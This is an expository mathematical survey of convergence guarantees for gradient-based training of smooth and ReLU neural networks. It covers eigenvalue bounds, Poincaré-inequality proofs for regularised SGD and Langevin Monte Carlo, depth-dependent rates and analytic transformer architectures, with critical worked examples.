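The proof uses one term of the power series, with a degree p of about 1/γ, chosen so that the inputs have at least n different p-fold products of coordinates. λ can be large only if no input's list of products lies close to the span of the other lists. The distance from one list to that span is a polynomial in the noise, and a polynomial in Gaussian variables with substantial variance is rarely close to zero. The noise therefore ensures the same kind of independence that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's condition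 ν > 0 requires for two-fold products.

Adding layers can remove the need for an assumption about the data's dimension. For tanh networks with a number of layers of order log(1/δ), Panigrahi and colleagues require only δ-separated inputs. With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue for the weights of the last hidden layer is at least exp(−C√(log n)) for a constant C. This bound shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n and, combined with an existing convergence theorem, gives zero training error for bounded labels. The required width is of order n⁸ times a factor exponential in the depth.

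Depth helps because each random tanh layer pushes nearby inputs apart. Suppose the layer rescales its outputs to keep their length close to 1. If two inputs have inner product ρ close to 1, a very wide layer multiplies the gap 1 − ρ by about

E[σ′(z)²]/E[σ(z)²] = 0.464/0.394 ≈ 1.18.

Since 1 − ρ is about θ²/2, inputs ten times closer together need about 28 extra layers to reach the same separation. The network may therefore have to be very deep, even with the logarithm in the theorem.

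### Experiments with four activations

Panigrahi and colleagues tested the theory on 10 and 50 evenly spaced points on a circle. They lifted the points at random to the unit sphere in 10 dimensions and gave them random labels of ±1. They trained networks with a million hidden neurons, a fixed output layer and a step size of 0.001, and averaged the results over five runs. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors hardly changed during training, so the networks were in the lazy regime. ReLU reached zero error much faster than the other activations, and ELU was faster than tanh and SiLU. ReLU and ELU also had larger eigenvalues at the start.

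The lift cannot have kept opposite points exactly opposite. Otherwise a ReLU network without bias terms could not have fitted most random labels, for the same reason as in the hexagon example.

The negative theorem doesn't apply to the subset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images whose separation was at least 0.1, because their variation was spread over far more than log n ≈ 9 dimensions. At the start of training, a network with 100,000 neurons had larger eigenvalues with ReLU than with the other activations, but ELU and tanh differed little. Panigrahi and colleagues think this is because the images are closer to the setting of their positive theorem.

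They then trained both layers on these images by stochastic gradient descent with a classification loss. ReLU again converged fastest, but this time the eigenvalues and eigenvectors changed considerably, so the initial matrix can explain only the first few steps of training. Panigrahi and colleagues also note that other architectures and data sets can reverse the ranking.

Murray and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of tanh and ReLU networks with 500 neurons per layer on batches of 200 images from the Caltech101 image collection. The tanh spectrum was closer to that of a linear network, as the faster decay of its coefficients suggests. For both activations, the eigenvalues fell off faster on the images than on Gaussian inputs.

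Outside the lazy regime, there is some evidence that the weights move in fewer directions during training when the activation is smooth. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) describes four-layer networks trained on 2,000 examples from four classes. A middle group of singular directions of the first-layer weights moved noticeably more slowly with ELU, GELU and SiLU than with ReLU and two leaky variants. The experiment did not measure how fast the loss fell.

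### Labels, initial weights and step size

A small eigenvalue slows training only if the initial residuals have a sizeable component along its eigenvector. If two nearby inputs have the same label, the difference between their residuals starts near zero, so its slow decay matters little. Random labels, as in the circle experiment, have a component along nearly every eigenvector, so they are much harder to fit.

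The negative theorem therefore limits training speed but doesn't rule out convergence. As long as λ is positive, a wide enough tanh network still reaches zero training error, but the required width and training time can be enormous. The theorem about training also requires a step size of at most order λ/n², which is tiny when λ is. Panigrahi and colleagues leave larger steps as an open problem.

λ also depends on the scale of the initial weights. Multiplying them by ten makes tanh behave more like a step function and, in the two-input example, raises λ from 0.38θ² to about 2.1θ² when θ is well below 0.1. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* also finds that, for fixed hidden neurons, larger input weights slow the decay of the eigenvalues. Common initialisations instead give each input weight a variance of about 1/d. For unit-length inputs, this keeps w·x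 close to zero, where tanh is nearly linear. Panigrahi and colleagues prove an even smaller upper bound on λ for this case, with an extra factor √d in the exponent.

The smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel can also be larger for some infinitely smooth activations than for ReLU. *Analyzing the Neural Tangent Kernel of Periodically Activated Coordinate Networks* (2024) proves that, for the cosine, this eigenvalue grows at least as fast as the width of one layer to the power 1.5. The corresponding lower bound for ReLU grows in proportion to the width. In experiments with three-layer networks, the eigenvalue also grew much faster for the cosine than for ReLU. These results concern growth with width, so they don't contradict the bounds for many inputs in few dimensions.

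## Can a smooth two-layer network reach a global minimum on any data?

A smooth two-layer network can reach a global minimum of a regularised loss on any bounded data, but the guaranteed rate of convergence may be far too slow to be useful. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (Gopalani and Mukherjee, 2022) proves this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on sigmoid and tanh networks of any width. The result holds even if two identical inputs have different labels. The proof requires a penalty on the weights that is often strong enough to make the loss convex.

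### The theorem

The output weights aⱼ stay fixed, and SGD trains only the input weights. If W is the matrix of all input weights, the loss is

L̃(W) = (1/n) Σᵢ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In this section, λ is the strength of the penalty and not an eigenvalue. Let B be the largest input length, ‖a‖ the length of the vector of output weights, and M the largest slope of the activation. The theorem requires

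λ > λ_c = 2M²B²‖a‖².

If ‖a‖B = 1, the threshold λ_c is 1/8 for the sigmoid and 2 for tanh, at any width. For any ε > 0, SGD with a constant step size of order ε then brings the expected value of L̃ to within ε of its minimum in on the order of 1/ε steps, provided the initial weights come from a suitable distribution.

The proof establishes convergence to a global minimum of the regularised loss, which does not guarantee zero training error. It models SGD as a random process and shows that the process settles into a distribution concentrated near the global minimum.

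### How growth at infinity gives a Poincaré inequality

The proof depends on how fast the loss grows for large weights. A function F is a Villani function, named after the mathematician Cédric Villani, if

- F is infinitely differentiable;
- F(W) tends to infinity as ‖W‖ does;
- e^(−2F/s) has a finite integral for every s > 0;
- V = ‖∇F‖²/s − ΔF tends to infinity as ‖W‖ does, for every s > 0.

Here ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives of F with respect to each weight. The last condition requires the slope to outweigh the curvature far from the origin.

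The Gibbs measure μ is the probability distribution with density proportional to e^(−2F/s). When s is small, it concentrates near the global minima of F. It satisfies a Poincaré inequality if there is a constant κ > 0 such that

Var(h) ≤ (s/2κ) E‖∇h‖²

for every smooth function h that vanishes outside a bounded region, with the variance and average taken under μ. In other words, a function can vary a lot under μ only if it is steep where μ has mass. The constant κ is tiny when μ has two well-separated peaks, because h can then be 0 near one peak and 1 near the other, and change only where there is almost no mass.

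Every Villani function has a Gibbs measure with some κ > 0. To see why, substitute g = he^(−F/s) and integrate by parts, which gives

s E‖∇h‖² ≥ E[V h²].

Far from the origin, V is large, so h² can be large on average there only if the gradient is also large. Inside a large ball, the density of μ lies between two positive constants, so a classical Poincaré inequality for bounded regions applies. Combining the two parts gives the result. The argument shows that κ is positive, but not that it is large enough to be useful.

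### From the inequality to convergence

Shi, Su and Jordan (2023), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, model SGD with step size s by the stochastic differential equation

dW = −∇L̃(W) dt + √s dZ,

where Z is Brownian motion and one unit of time corresponds to 1/s steps. The equation adds noise of the same size in every direction and at all weights. They describe it as a simple model, since the noise in real SGD depends on the weights and the data.

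Under this equation, the distribution ρ of the weights approaches the Gibbs measure μ of L̃. Let D² be the integral of (ρ − μ)²/μ. D² falls at rate s E‖∇(ρ/μ)‖², which is at least 2κD² by the Poincaré inequality. The distance D therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−κt), much as the loss decays exponentially under the PL inequality.

After k steps, as long as ks is at most some fixed time T, the bound on the expected loss is

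E[L̃(Wₖ)] − min L̃ ≤ (A + B_T)s + C D(0) e^(−κsk).

The term A s bounds the excess loss under the Gibbs measure, and B_T s bounds the error from replacing SGD with the differential equation up to time T. The constant C is the root mean square of the excess loss under the Gibbs measure.

Near a quadratic minimum, the excess loss under the Gibbs measure is s/4 per trained weight, where s is the step size. A network with 100 neurons and 20 input coordinates has 2,000 trained weights, so the excess is 500s. Keeping it below 0.01 requires a step size below 0.00002.

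### Where ReLU breaks the argument

The sum of second derivatives ΔL̃ contains the average over the examples of

aⱼrᵢσ″(wⱼ·xᵢ)‖xᵢ‖²,

where rᵢ is again the residual. For ReLU, σ″ is undefined at zero, so L̃ is not a Villani function. The smooth approximation ln(1 + e^(kz))/k doesn't help here either, because this term can then be of order k‖W‖ wherever wⱼ·xᵢ = 0. The squared gradient outweighs it only once ‖W‖ exceeds a multiple of ks/λ². As the approximation approaches ReLU, the ball in the proof grows without limit, and the bound on κ becomes useless.

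The Poincaré inequality itself still holds for ReLU. Since zσ′(z) = σ(z), the product W·∇f equals f, and

W·∇L̃ = λ‖W‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)f(xᵢ) ≥ λ‖W‖² − (1/4n) Σᵢ yᵢ².

This is enough for a Poincaré inequality at every λ > 0, by a standard criterion that uses only first derivatives of the loss. The remaining obstacle is that going from the differential equation to SGD requires a Lipschitz gradient.

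### The initial weights and the hidden constants

The theorem requires the initial distribution to satisfy

D(0) ≤ εe^(κT)/(2C).

A longer time T relaxes this condition but, according to Gopalani and Mukherjee, forces a smaller step size and more steps.

The distance D(0) must at least be finite, which rules out many common initialisations. For a bounded activation, 1/μ grows like e^(λ‖W‖²/s), so Gaussian initial weights give a finite distance only if their variance is below s/λ. With λ = 0.13 and s = 0.001, the variance must be below about 0.008, but a common choice for 20 input coordinates is 1/20 = 0.05. Since s is of order ε, no single Gaussian initialisation works for every ε.

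The factor e^(κT) may also be barely larger than 1. Shi and colleagues show that, for a broad class of nonconvex losses, κ is of order e^(−2H/s), where H measures the height of the barriers between minima. With s = 0.00002, even a barrier of 0.001 makes κ of order e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For any realistic T, the initial distribution must therefore already be close to the Gibbs measure, which is concentrated near the global minimum.

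This is expected because the noise in SGD fades as the step size shrinks, so over a fixed time T, SGD follows gradient flow more closely. Gradient flow cannot leave a bad local minimum, so for small ε, a guarantee with fixed T must rely on the initial distribution to avoid such minima.

Gopalani and Mukherjee do not give numerical values for κ, A or B_T, and the rate of order 1/ε does not show how these constants depend on the width, the dimension and the data. The theorem has no separation condition, but difficult data can still make κ tiny.

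### Is the threshold necessary?

For a bounded activation, any positive λ is enough. Gopalani and Mukherjee bound the network's output using only the activation's Lipschitz constant, so their proof allows the output to grow in proportion to ‖W‖. The data term's gradient can then cancel part of the penalty's gradient, and the proof requires λ > λ_c to ensure that the penalty's gradient is larger.

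But the sigmoid and tanh never exceed 1 in size, so |f(x)| ≤ Σ|aⱼ|. The gradient of the data term therefore has length at most

G = MB‖a‖(max|yᵢ| + Σ|aⱼ|),

which does not depend on W. It follows that ‖∇L̃‖ ≥ λ‖W‖ − G. The second derivatives are bounded too, so V grows like λ²‖W‖²/s for every λ > 0. The other three conditions also hold, and L̃ is a Villani function.

This makes the theorem more general, since a small penalty lets the training loss get close to its lowest possible value. But a weaker penalty can also make separate minima and a tiny κ more likely.

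### When the penalty makes the loss convex

At the published threshold, by contrast, the problem is often easy. Suppose the output weights are ±1/√m, the inputs have length 1, and the labels are at most 1 in size. For one example, the second-derivative matrix of the data term is

∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

The first part has no negative eigenvalues. As in the section on width, ∇²f has one block aⱼσ″(wⱼ·x)xxᵀ per neuron, so for the sigmoid none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1/(6√3·√m) in size. The residual f − y is at most √m + 1. The second part can therefore lower the curvature by at most

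(√m + 1)/(6√3·√m) = (1 + 1/√m)/(6√3).

The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction. If λ exceeds this bound, L̃ is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above a positive constant. The bound is about 0.106 for 100 neurons and is below λ_c = 1/8 for every width of 12 or more.

A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent without noise finds from any starting point. With 100 neurons and λ = 0.13, the curvature of the loss lies between 0.024 and 0.299. With a step size of 1/0.299, each step removes at least 8% of the excess loss, so about 80 steps reduce it by a factor of 1,000. Shi and colleagues' rate κ is then at least 0.024 at any step size, and so is no longer exponentially small.

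Strong convexity also limits what the trained network can represent. Swapping two neurons with the same output weight doesn't change the loss, so at the unique minimum these neurons must have identical input weights. The trained network therefore has at most two different neurons, however wide it is.

The theorem covers some nonconvex losses because λ_c does not depend on the size of the labels. Consider one sigmoid neuron with output weight 1 and three unit-length inputs in the plane, 120° apart, each with the label 20. With λ = 0.13, the loss is 190.1 at w = 0 but 189.4 at a point of length 4 directly opposite one of the inputs. Rotating w by 120° leaves the loss unchanged, and the minimum is not at w = 0, so the loss has at least three global minima and is not convex. For losses like this one, κ may be exponentially small.

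### How much of the signal remains

The penalty at λ_c also prevents a wide network from learning most of what it otherwise could from the data. Suppose half the output weights are 1/√m and half are −1/√m, so that the output is zero when W = 0. At the minimum, the gradient of the data term must balance the gradient of the penalty, which for λ = 1/8 gives ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ 2/√m. The sigmoid is almost linear this close to zero, and the whole network differs from a linear function v·x by at most 1/(6m).

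Producing this linear function requires ‖W‖² ≈ 16‖v‖². The network therefore behaves like linear regression with a penalty of (16λ/2)‖v‖² = ‖v‖². For unit-length inputs, this penalty shrinks the predictions to at most a third of those of ordinary linear regression, and to 1/41 if the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere in 20 dimensions.

Gopalani and Mukherjee point out that shrinking the output weights can make λ_c as small as desired. But the input weights must then be larger to produce the same function, so the effective penalty on v stays the same. Scaling down the inputs doesn't reduce it either.

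Their experimental results are more favourable. They trained sigmoid networks of various widths on 20 input coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with labels equal to sin(π‖x‖²/20) plus noise with variance 0.25. Test loss was only slightly higher with λ above 1/8 than with λ up to 10,000 times smaller. However, this task is a weak test for lost signal. Without the noise, the labels cluster around 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a constant prediction comes within about 5% of the lowest possible squared error.

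In another experiment, they added heavy-tailed noise to 50% or 90% of the training labels. Even at λ = 0.13, the test loss on clean data rose with the share of noisy labels. They take this as evidence that the penalty does not outweigh the data. But the predictions of a heavily penalised linear regression also depend on every label, so sensitivity to noise does not show that the penalty is weak. These runs used ordinary initial weights instead of those the theorem requires, and SGD still converged.

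### Logistic loss and softplus

Gopalani, Jha and Mukherjee (2023) extend the theorem to classification with labels ±1 in *Global Convergence of SGD For Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets*. The threshold is a quarter of the previous one, or 1/32 for the sigmoid when ‖a‖B = 1. They also state a bound for any initial distribution with finite D(0), with C D(0)e^(−κsk) as an explicit error term. This makes the condition on the initial weights clearer but doesn't remove it, because the term may stay large for as long as the bound applies.

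The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1, so the data term can lower the curvature by at most max|σ″|/√m under the same assumptions on the inputs and output weights. This bound tends to zero as the width m grows, so for any fixed λ > 0, the training objective is convex once the network is wide enough.

Shrinking the outputs does less harm in classification, where only their signs matter. In experiments on synthetic data and on MNIST digits, Gopalani and colleagues found networks with high accuracy near the threshold.

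Softplus is unbounded, so the squared loss no longer has a Lipschitz gradient, and the proof for SGD doesn't apply. Gopalani and Mukherjee instead prove that the stochastic differential equation brings the expected loss within ε of the minimum, at the exponential rate κ, if s is small enough. They use the same formula for λ_c, which gives λ_c = 2 when ‖a‖B = 1.

Again, any positive λ satisfies the growth condition. For softplus, zσ′(z) differs from σ(z) by at most ln 2, so W·∇f stays within a constant of f. As with ReLU, W·∇L̃ is therefore at least λ‖W‖² minus a constant. The second derivatives grow at most in proportion to ‖W‖, so the squared gradient exceeds them when ‖W‖ is large.

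With softplus and the squared loss, no penalty makes the problem convex if the output weights have both signs. For an input x with label y, one neuron with a positive output weight can make the output f very large while another, with a negative output weight aⱼ, has wⱼ·x = 0. The curvature of the loss in wⱼ then contains the term (f − y)aⱼσ″(0), which tends to minus infinity as f grows.

The table compares λ_c with the penalty that guarantees convexity, for output weights of both 1/√m and −1/√m, unit-length inputs and labels with absolute value at most 1.

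| Loss | Activation | λ_c | Convex above, for m = 100 | Widths at which λ_c guarantees convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Sigmoid | 0.125 | 0.106 | 12 or more |
| Squared | tanh | 2 | 0.85 | All |
| Squared | Softplus | 2 | Never | None |
| Logistic | Sigmoid | 0.031 | 0.0096 | 10 or more |
| Logistic | tanh | 0.5 | 0.077 | 3 or more |
| Logistic | Softplus | 0.5 | 0.025 | All |

### Langevin Monte Carlo

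Adding Gaussian noise to gradient descent makes the noise in the algorithm match the noise in the theory. This method, called Langevin Monte Carlo, follows the rule

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ − (2h/s)∇L̃(Wₖ) + √(2h) gₖ,

where h sets the step size and gₖ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal variables. Here s controls the amount of noise relative to the gradient, so it no longer has to shrink with the step size. Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size and Data*, analyse it for sigmoid and tanh networks with the squared and logistic losses.

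They prove that the distribution of the weights comes within ε of the Gibbs measure in on the order of 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. They measure the difference by the Rényi divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. They also bound the expected regularised loss on new data. This loss approaches its minimum if the sample is large enough, s is small enough and training runs for long enough.

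The result allows a wide class of initial distributions, which no longer have to be close to the Gibbs measure. It also applies to a discrete algorithm without relying on an approximation that holds only up to a fixed time. But the output weights are still fixed, and the thresholds λ_c are the same.

The Poincaré constant, which is s/(2κ) in the notation above, also remains unknown. The number of steps grows with the square of this constant and the cube of the number of trained weights. The bound on new data includes an error term proportional to the constant divided by the sample size. Kumar and colleagues note that general upper bounds on the constant are exponential in the number of weights, and they list finding a better bound as a very challenging open problem. A small excess loss requires a small s, which makes the constant exponentially large if barriers separate the minima.

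Kumar and colleagues also mention a proof that needs no threshold. If the data term is Lipschitz, adding a strongly convex penalty gives the Gibbs measure a log-Sobolev inequality, which is stronger than the Poincaré inequality. The penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² is strongly convex for every λ > 0, which agrees with the calculation for bounded activations. Kumar and colleagues prefer the method based on Villani functions because it also covers cases where the data term is not Lipschitz, such as softplus with the squared loss. For those networks, it is still unknown whether any discrete noisy gradient method converges.

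Their main experiment shows how strong the penalty is at the threshold. They trained tanh networks with 16 to 1,024 neurons on labels 2 sin(πx) for x between −½ and ½, with ‖a‖ = 2 and λ just above λ_c = 2. The training loss ended between 1.50 and 1.56.

The mean square of these labels is 2, so a network that outputs only zeros has a mean squared error of 2. The best straight line through the origin has an error of 0.03. The linear approximation above predicts an error of 1.48 at λ = 2, close to the reported losses. The networks thus learned little more than a line with about a seventh of the slope of the best line.

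AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, gave similar results with the same penalty. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that Langevin Monte Carlo is a good model of practical training, but two methods that both find the minimum of a heavily penalised loss would agree even if it were a poor one. The two methods also performed similarly with λ below the threshold, where the published theorem does not apply. The calculation for bounded activations extends the Poincaré inequality to that range but gives no useful bound on its constant.

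## What is guaranteed for networks of any depth and width?

If the activation is smooth, gradient descent with a suitable step size makes the gradient arbitrarily small in a network of any depth and width, from any initial weights and on any data set. Mu and Klabjan prove this with an explicit rate. This is convergence to a stationary point, the weakest of the four conclusions in the opening section, so the loss may stay high. For ReLU networks, the corresponding results need extra conditions and mostly give no rate.

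### A rate that holds for any data

Mu and Klabjan consider feedforward networks of the form

f(x; θ) = σ_L(w_L σ_{L−1}(… w₂ σ₁(w₁x))),

where each w is a matrix of weights and each activation acts on every coordinate separately. In this section, L is the number of layers, and ℒ(θ) is the training loss averaged over the examples. Gradient descent trains all the layers. The activations must have a bounded and Lipschitz slope, as linear functions, tanh, the sigmoid, softplus, GELU and SiLU do. The loss on each example must be non-negative and have a Lipschitz derivative with respect to the network's output. Squared error and binary cross-entropy both qualify.

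With a step size that depends on the current weights and loss, the smallest gradient in the first T steps satisfies

min ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ C/T^(1/L).

The constant C depends on the width, the size of the inputs, and the initial weights and loss, and it grows exponentially with the number of layers L. Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 takes 10^L times as many steps, or 100 times as many for two layers and 10,000 for four. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size gives the faster rate 1/T at every depth.

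### How curvature grows with the weights

The ordinary descent lemma fails for these networks because the curvature of the loss has no upper limit, as in the opening section's tanh example. A linear network with one neuron per layer, f = w₁w₂…w_L x, shows the effect of depth. For the squared error (f − y)² and x = 1, the second derivative with respect to w₁ is 2(w₂…w_L)², a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the weights. Doubling all the weights of a four-layer network therefore makes this second derivative 64 times as large.

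Mu and Klabjan show that the curvature never grows faster than this. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights of layer ℓ is a product of two factors. The activations of the layer below grow at most like ‖θ‖^(ℓ−1), and the sensitivity of the output to layer ℓ grows at most like ‖θ‖^(L−ℓ). Following how both factors change from one layer to the next leads to the bound

‖∇ℒ(θ′) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖ ≤ C₁(1 + √ℒ(θ)) P(‖θ‖, ‖θ′‖) ‖θ′ − θ‖,

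where P is a polynomial of degree 2L − 2. The square root of the loss appears because the second derivatives of the output enter the loss multiplied by the residuals.

This bound involves the weights at both ends of the step, but the step size has to be chosen before the new weights exist. The proof therefore uses the fact that ‖θ′‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ + ‖θ′ − θ‖. Integrating along the step, as in the ordinary descent lemma, then gives an upper bound on ℒ(θ′) that contains only the current weights and powers of the step length from 2 to 2L. The following step size keeps all these powers under control:

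ηₜ = 1 / [ρ(1 + √ℒ(θₜ)) (1 + ‖θₜ‖ + … + ‖θₜ‖^(2L−2))].

Each of the 2L − 1 extra terms is then at most ηₜ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖²/(2L), so the loss falls by at least that amount at every step. The constant ρ depends on the architecture, the inputs, the activation and the loss function.

### Why the steps do not shrink too fast

Summing the decreases over T steps gives

Σ ηₜ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2Lℒ(θ₀).

If S is the sum of the first T step sizes, the smallest squared gradient is therefore at most 2Lℒ(θ₀)/S. This bound does not approach zero if the weights grow and the steps shrink so quickly that S stays bounded as T increases.

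Mu and Klabjan rule this out by proving, by induction, that ‖θ‖ grows no faster than T^(1/(2L)). A shorter calculation gives the same final rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total distance the weights travel satisfies

Σ ηₜ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖ ≤ √S · √(2Lℒ(θ₀)).

The weights are therefore at most of order √S, and the next step size is at least of order 1/S^(L−1). Adding a step of this size to S increases S^L by at least a constant. After T steps, S^L is at least of order T, so S is at least of order T^(1/L).

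The rate is thus a worst case in which the weights keep growing. It is not known whether any network actually converges this slowly.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Mu and Klabjan trained GELU networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 neurons per hidden layer, batches of 512 examples and cross-entropy loss. They kept the way the step size depends on the weights and the loss but replaced the constant ρ with one they tuned. For a four-layer network, training with this rule converged faster and more stably than with constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. The steps started large and shrank as the weights grew.

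For a four-layer GELU network with 3,072 inputs between −1 and 1, a weight norm of 20 and a binary cross-entropy loss of 1, the theorem's formula gives a step size of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. The constant step sizes in the experiments were more than 10¹⁷ times as large. The experiments therefore support the form of the rule but not the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover random batches.

A second experiment tested the effect of depth. Adding layers normally adds weights, so the researchers kept the number of weights fixed by making all the layers share a single set. Deeper networks converged more slowly, and the eight-layer network was the slowest. Mu and Klabjan take this as a sign that the dependence on L is real, at least for the broader class of networks their proof covers. But the slowdown also occurred with constant step sizes, so the shrinking steps in the proof cannot be its only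 cause. In separate runs without shared weights, deeper networks spent longer on an initial plateau.

The exception was the two-layer network with shared weights, which seemed to approach a stationary point at infinity in the run described in the opening section. Its loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. When the researchers extended training from 100 to 1,000 epochs, the weights kept growing but the loss hardly changed. Growing weights are not a bad sign in themselves, because the cross-entropy loss can reach zero only at infinity, but this network's loss had stopped well above what the other networks achieved.

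### A stationary point can be useless

The all-zero tanh network from the opening section has zero gradient at any depth of two or more. Gradient descent that starts there never moves, yet it satisfies the theorem. Random initial weights avoid this exact point, but a whole region of starting weights can also lead training to a useless stationary point.

The function f(x) = tanh(awx) is a two-layer network with one linear hidden neuron and a tanh output. If the inputs are 1 and 10, with labels 1 and −1, the mean squared error is 1 when the network outputs only zeros. The lowest possible error is about 0.63, at aw ≈ −0.1.

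When training starts at a = w = 1, the initial outputs are 0.76 and almost exactly 1, so the second has the wrong sign. But tanh is so flat at 10 that the second example contributes about 600,000 times less to the gradient than the first. The first example therefore determines the direction of training, and aw keeps increasing. The gradient tends to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the loss falls only from 2.03 to 2, which is twice the loss of a network that outputs only zeros. Under gradient flow, the same happens from every start with aw above 0.24.

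The theorem also concerns the smallest gradient so far, which may occur early. Take a four-layer tanh network with one neuron per layer, all weights equal to 0.1, and a single example with input 1 and label 1. The squared gradient is already only about 0.000016, although the loss is almost 1. A small gradient at some step is therefore not evidence that training has finished.

### From softplus to ReLU

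The theorem covers arbitrarily close smooth approximations of ReLU, but its guarantee disappears in the limit as they approach ReLU. The softplus approximation from earlier sections, ln(1 + e^(kz))/k with sharpness k, differs from ReLU by at most (ln 2)/k. Mu and Klabjan's constant ρ contains the factor c^(3L), where c is the largest of 1 and the bounds on the activation's growth, slope and second derivative.

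| Sharpness k | Largest distance from ReLU | Largest second derivative | c^(3L) for four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.017 | 10 | 10¹² |
| 400 | 0.0017 | 100 | 10²⁴ |

At k = 40, the permitted step size is thus 10¹² times smaller than at k = 4 for the same weights and loss.

Most of this factor comes from simplifying the formula. By the chain rule, each term in the second derivative of the network's output contains σ″ only once, however many layers there are, and the proof uses the bound on σ″ only once per term. But the final formula replaces all the constants with the largest one. Keeping them separate would reduce the step size by a factor of about 10 instead of 10¹².

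The earlier example of one neuron with inputs 1 and −1, both with the label −1, shows a similar change. With softplus, the loss has its minimum at w = 0, where its second derivative is about 2.8 for k = 4 and 20.8 for k = 40. Gradient descent is stable near the minimum for step sizes below about 0.70 when k = 4 and 0.096 when k = 40. This limit tends to zero as k grows, and with ReLU every fixed step size leads to the oscillation described earlier.

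In this example, w = 0 is a stationary point for every k. With ReLU, however, the gradient on either side of w = 0 has size at least 1. Convergence results for ReLU therefore need a broader definition of a stationary point.

### Subgradient methods for ReLU networks

The generalised definition that Davis and colleagues use covers this example because the gradients near w = 0 approach −1 and 1, and the convex hull of these limits, the interval [−1, 1], contains zero.

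The proof of their theorem uses the fact that the graph of the loss consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly. This makes the chain rule hold almost everywhere along any path that follows the generalised gradients, even when the path crosses or runs along a kink. The loss therefore falls at a rate equal to the squared distance between zero and the set of generalised gradients until the path reaches a stationary point. For a general Lipschitz function, the chain rule can fail along such paths.

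Actual training takes finite, noisy steps. The theorem assumes that the step sizes shrink but have an infinite sum, so the weights can move any distance. It also assumes that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so the accumulated noise converges. Training therefore follows the continuous path more and more closely, and the loss converges.

The theorem requires the weights to stay bounded. Davis and colleagues suggest restricting them to a bounded set or adding a penalty that grows quickly enough, but either change alters the problem. In the tanh example above, limiting the size of a and w would stop training at the edge of the permitted region, with a loss still close to 2. Mu and Klabjan need no such restriction for smooth activations.

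### Gradient flow when the inputs have a density

Another way to handle the kink is to average over a continuous distribution of inputs, as the proofs for Gaussian inputs do. In *Convergence analysis for gradient flows in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jentzen and Riekert (2021) study two-layer ReLU networks with bias terms. The inputs have a density on a cube, and the target can be any continuous function. They define the gradient as the limit of the gradients for smooth approximations of ReLU. If gradient flow keeps the weights bounded, the expected loss converges to its value at a stationary point.

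The limit is the global minimum if the initial loss is already below that of every stationary point that is not a global minimum. This can be a very demanding condition. For inputs uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target function x, Jentzen and Riekert require an initial loss below

1/[12(2⌊m/2⌋ + 1)⁴],

where m is the number of hidden neurons and ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. The best constant prediction has a loss of 1/12. A network with one neuron only has to start below this value, but one with ten neurons must already account for more than 99.99% of the variation in the labels.

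A stronger conclusion holds if both the density and the target are piecewise polynomial. Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* that the weights then converge to a single stationary point unless their norm tends to infinity. The distance to that point shrinks at least as fast as some unspecified power of 1/t, and the loss approaches its final value at least as fast as a constant times 1/t.

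The proof uses a Łojasiewicz inequality, a weaker relative of the PL inequality. Near a stationary point, let E be the difference between the current loss and the loss at that point. The inequality requires

‖∇ℒ‖ ≥ cE^α

for some c > 0 and α < 1. The PL inequality has this form with α = ½, but it measures E from the lowest possible loss. Under gradient flow, E falls at rate ‖∇ℒ‖², which is at least c²E² when E is below 1. It follows that E is at most 1/(c²t). Since E measures the distance to the loss at a nearby stationary point, the inequality can hold even if that loss is high.

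Eberle and colleagues also show that gradient flow has a solution from every starting point if the inputs have a bounded density and the target is continuous. This isn't obvious, because the gradient can jump. The solution is unique if a neuron's input weights and bias must stay at zero once they have all reached it. These results cover the expected loss of two-layer networks, not the training loss on a finite data set.

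### Transformers built from analytic parts

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers networks whose parts are all analytic functions, which means that each can be written as a convergent power series near every point. Tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU are analytic, but ReLU is not. The attention and normalisation layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, are also analytic.

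The theorem's main condition on the data is that the n training inputs have a joint density, which gives degenerate cases such as duplicate inputs probability zero. The inputs need not be independent, and the labels can be arbitrary. Text and digital images take only finitely many values, so strictly speaking they do not meet the density condition. The main width condition applies to only one part of the network. In a transformer, it is enough for the last feedforward block to have more than nd hidden neurons, where d is the dimension of the inputs and outputs. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that means more than 100,000 neurons. Mu and Klabjan object that practical networks are never this wide. Wang notes that the bound may not be sharp, and for a simple feedforward block the proof uses only n of the neurons to establish the required independence.

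These conditions make the Gram matrix non-singular for almost all weights and inputs. Its determinant is an analytic function of the weights and inputs, so if it is non-zero for one choice of them, it is zero only on a set of volume zero. The result fails for ReLU, because an input can leave every neuron inactive across a region of weights, and the matrix is singular throughout that region.

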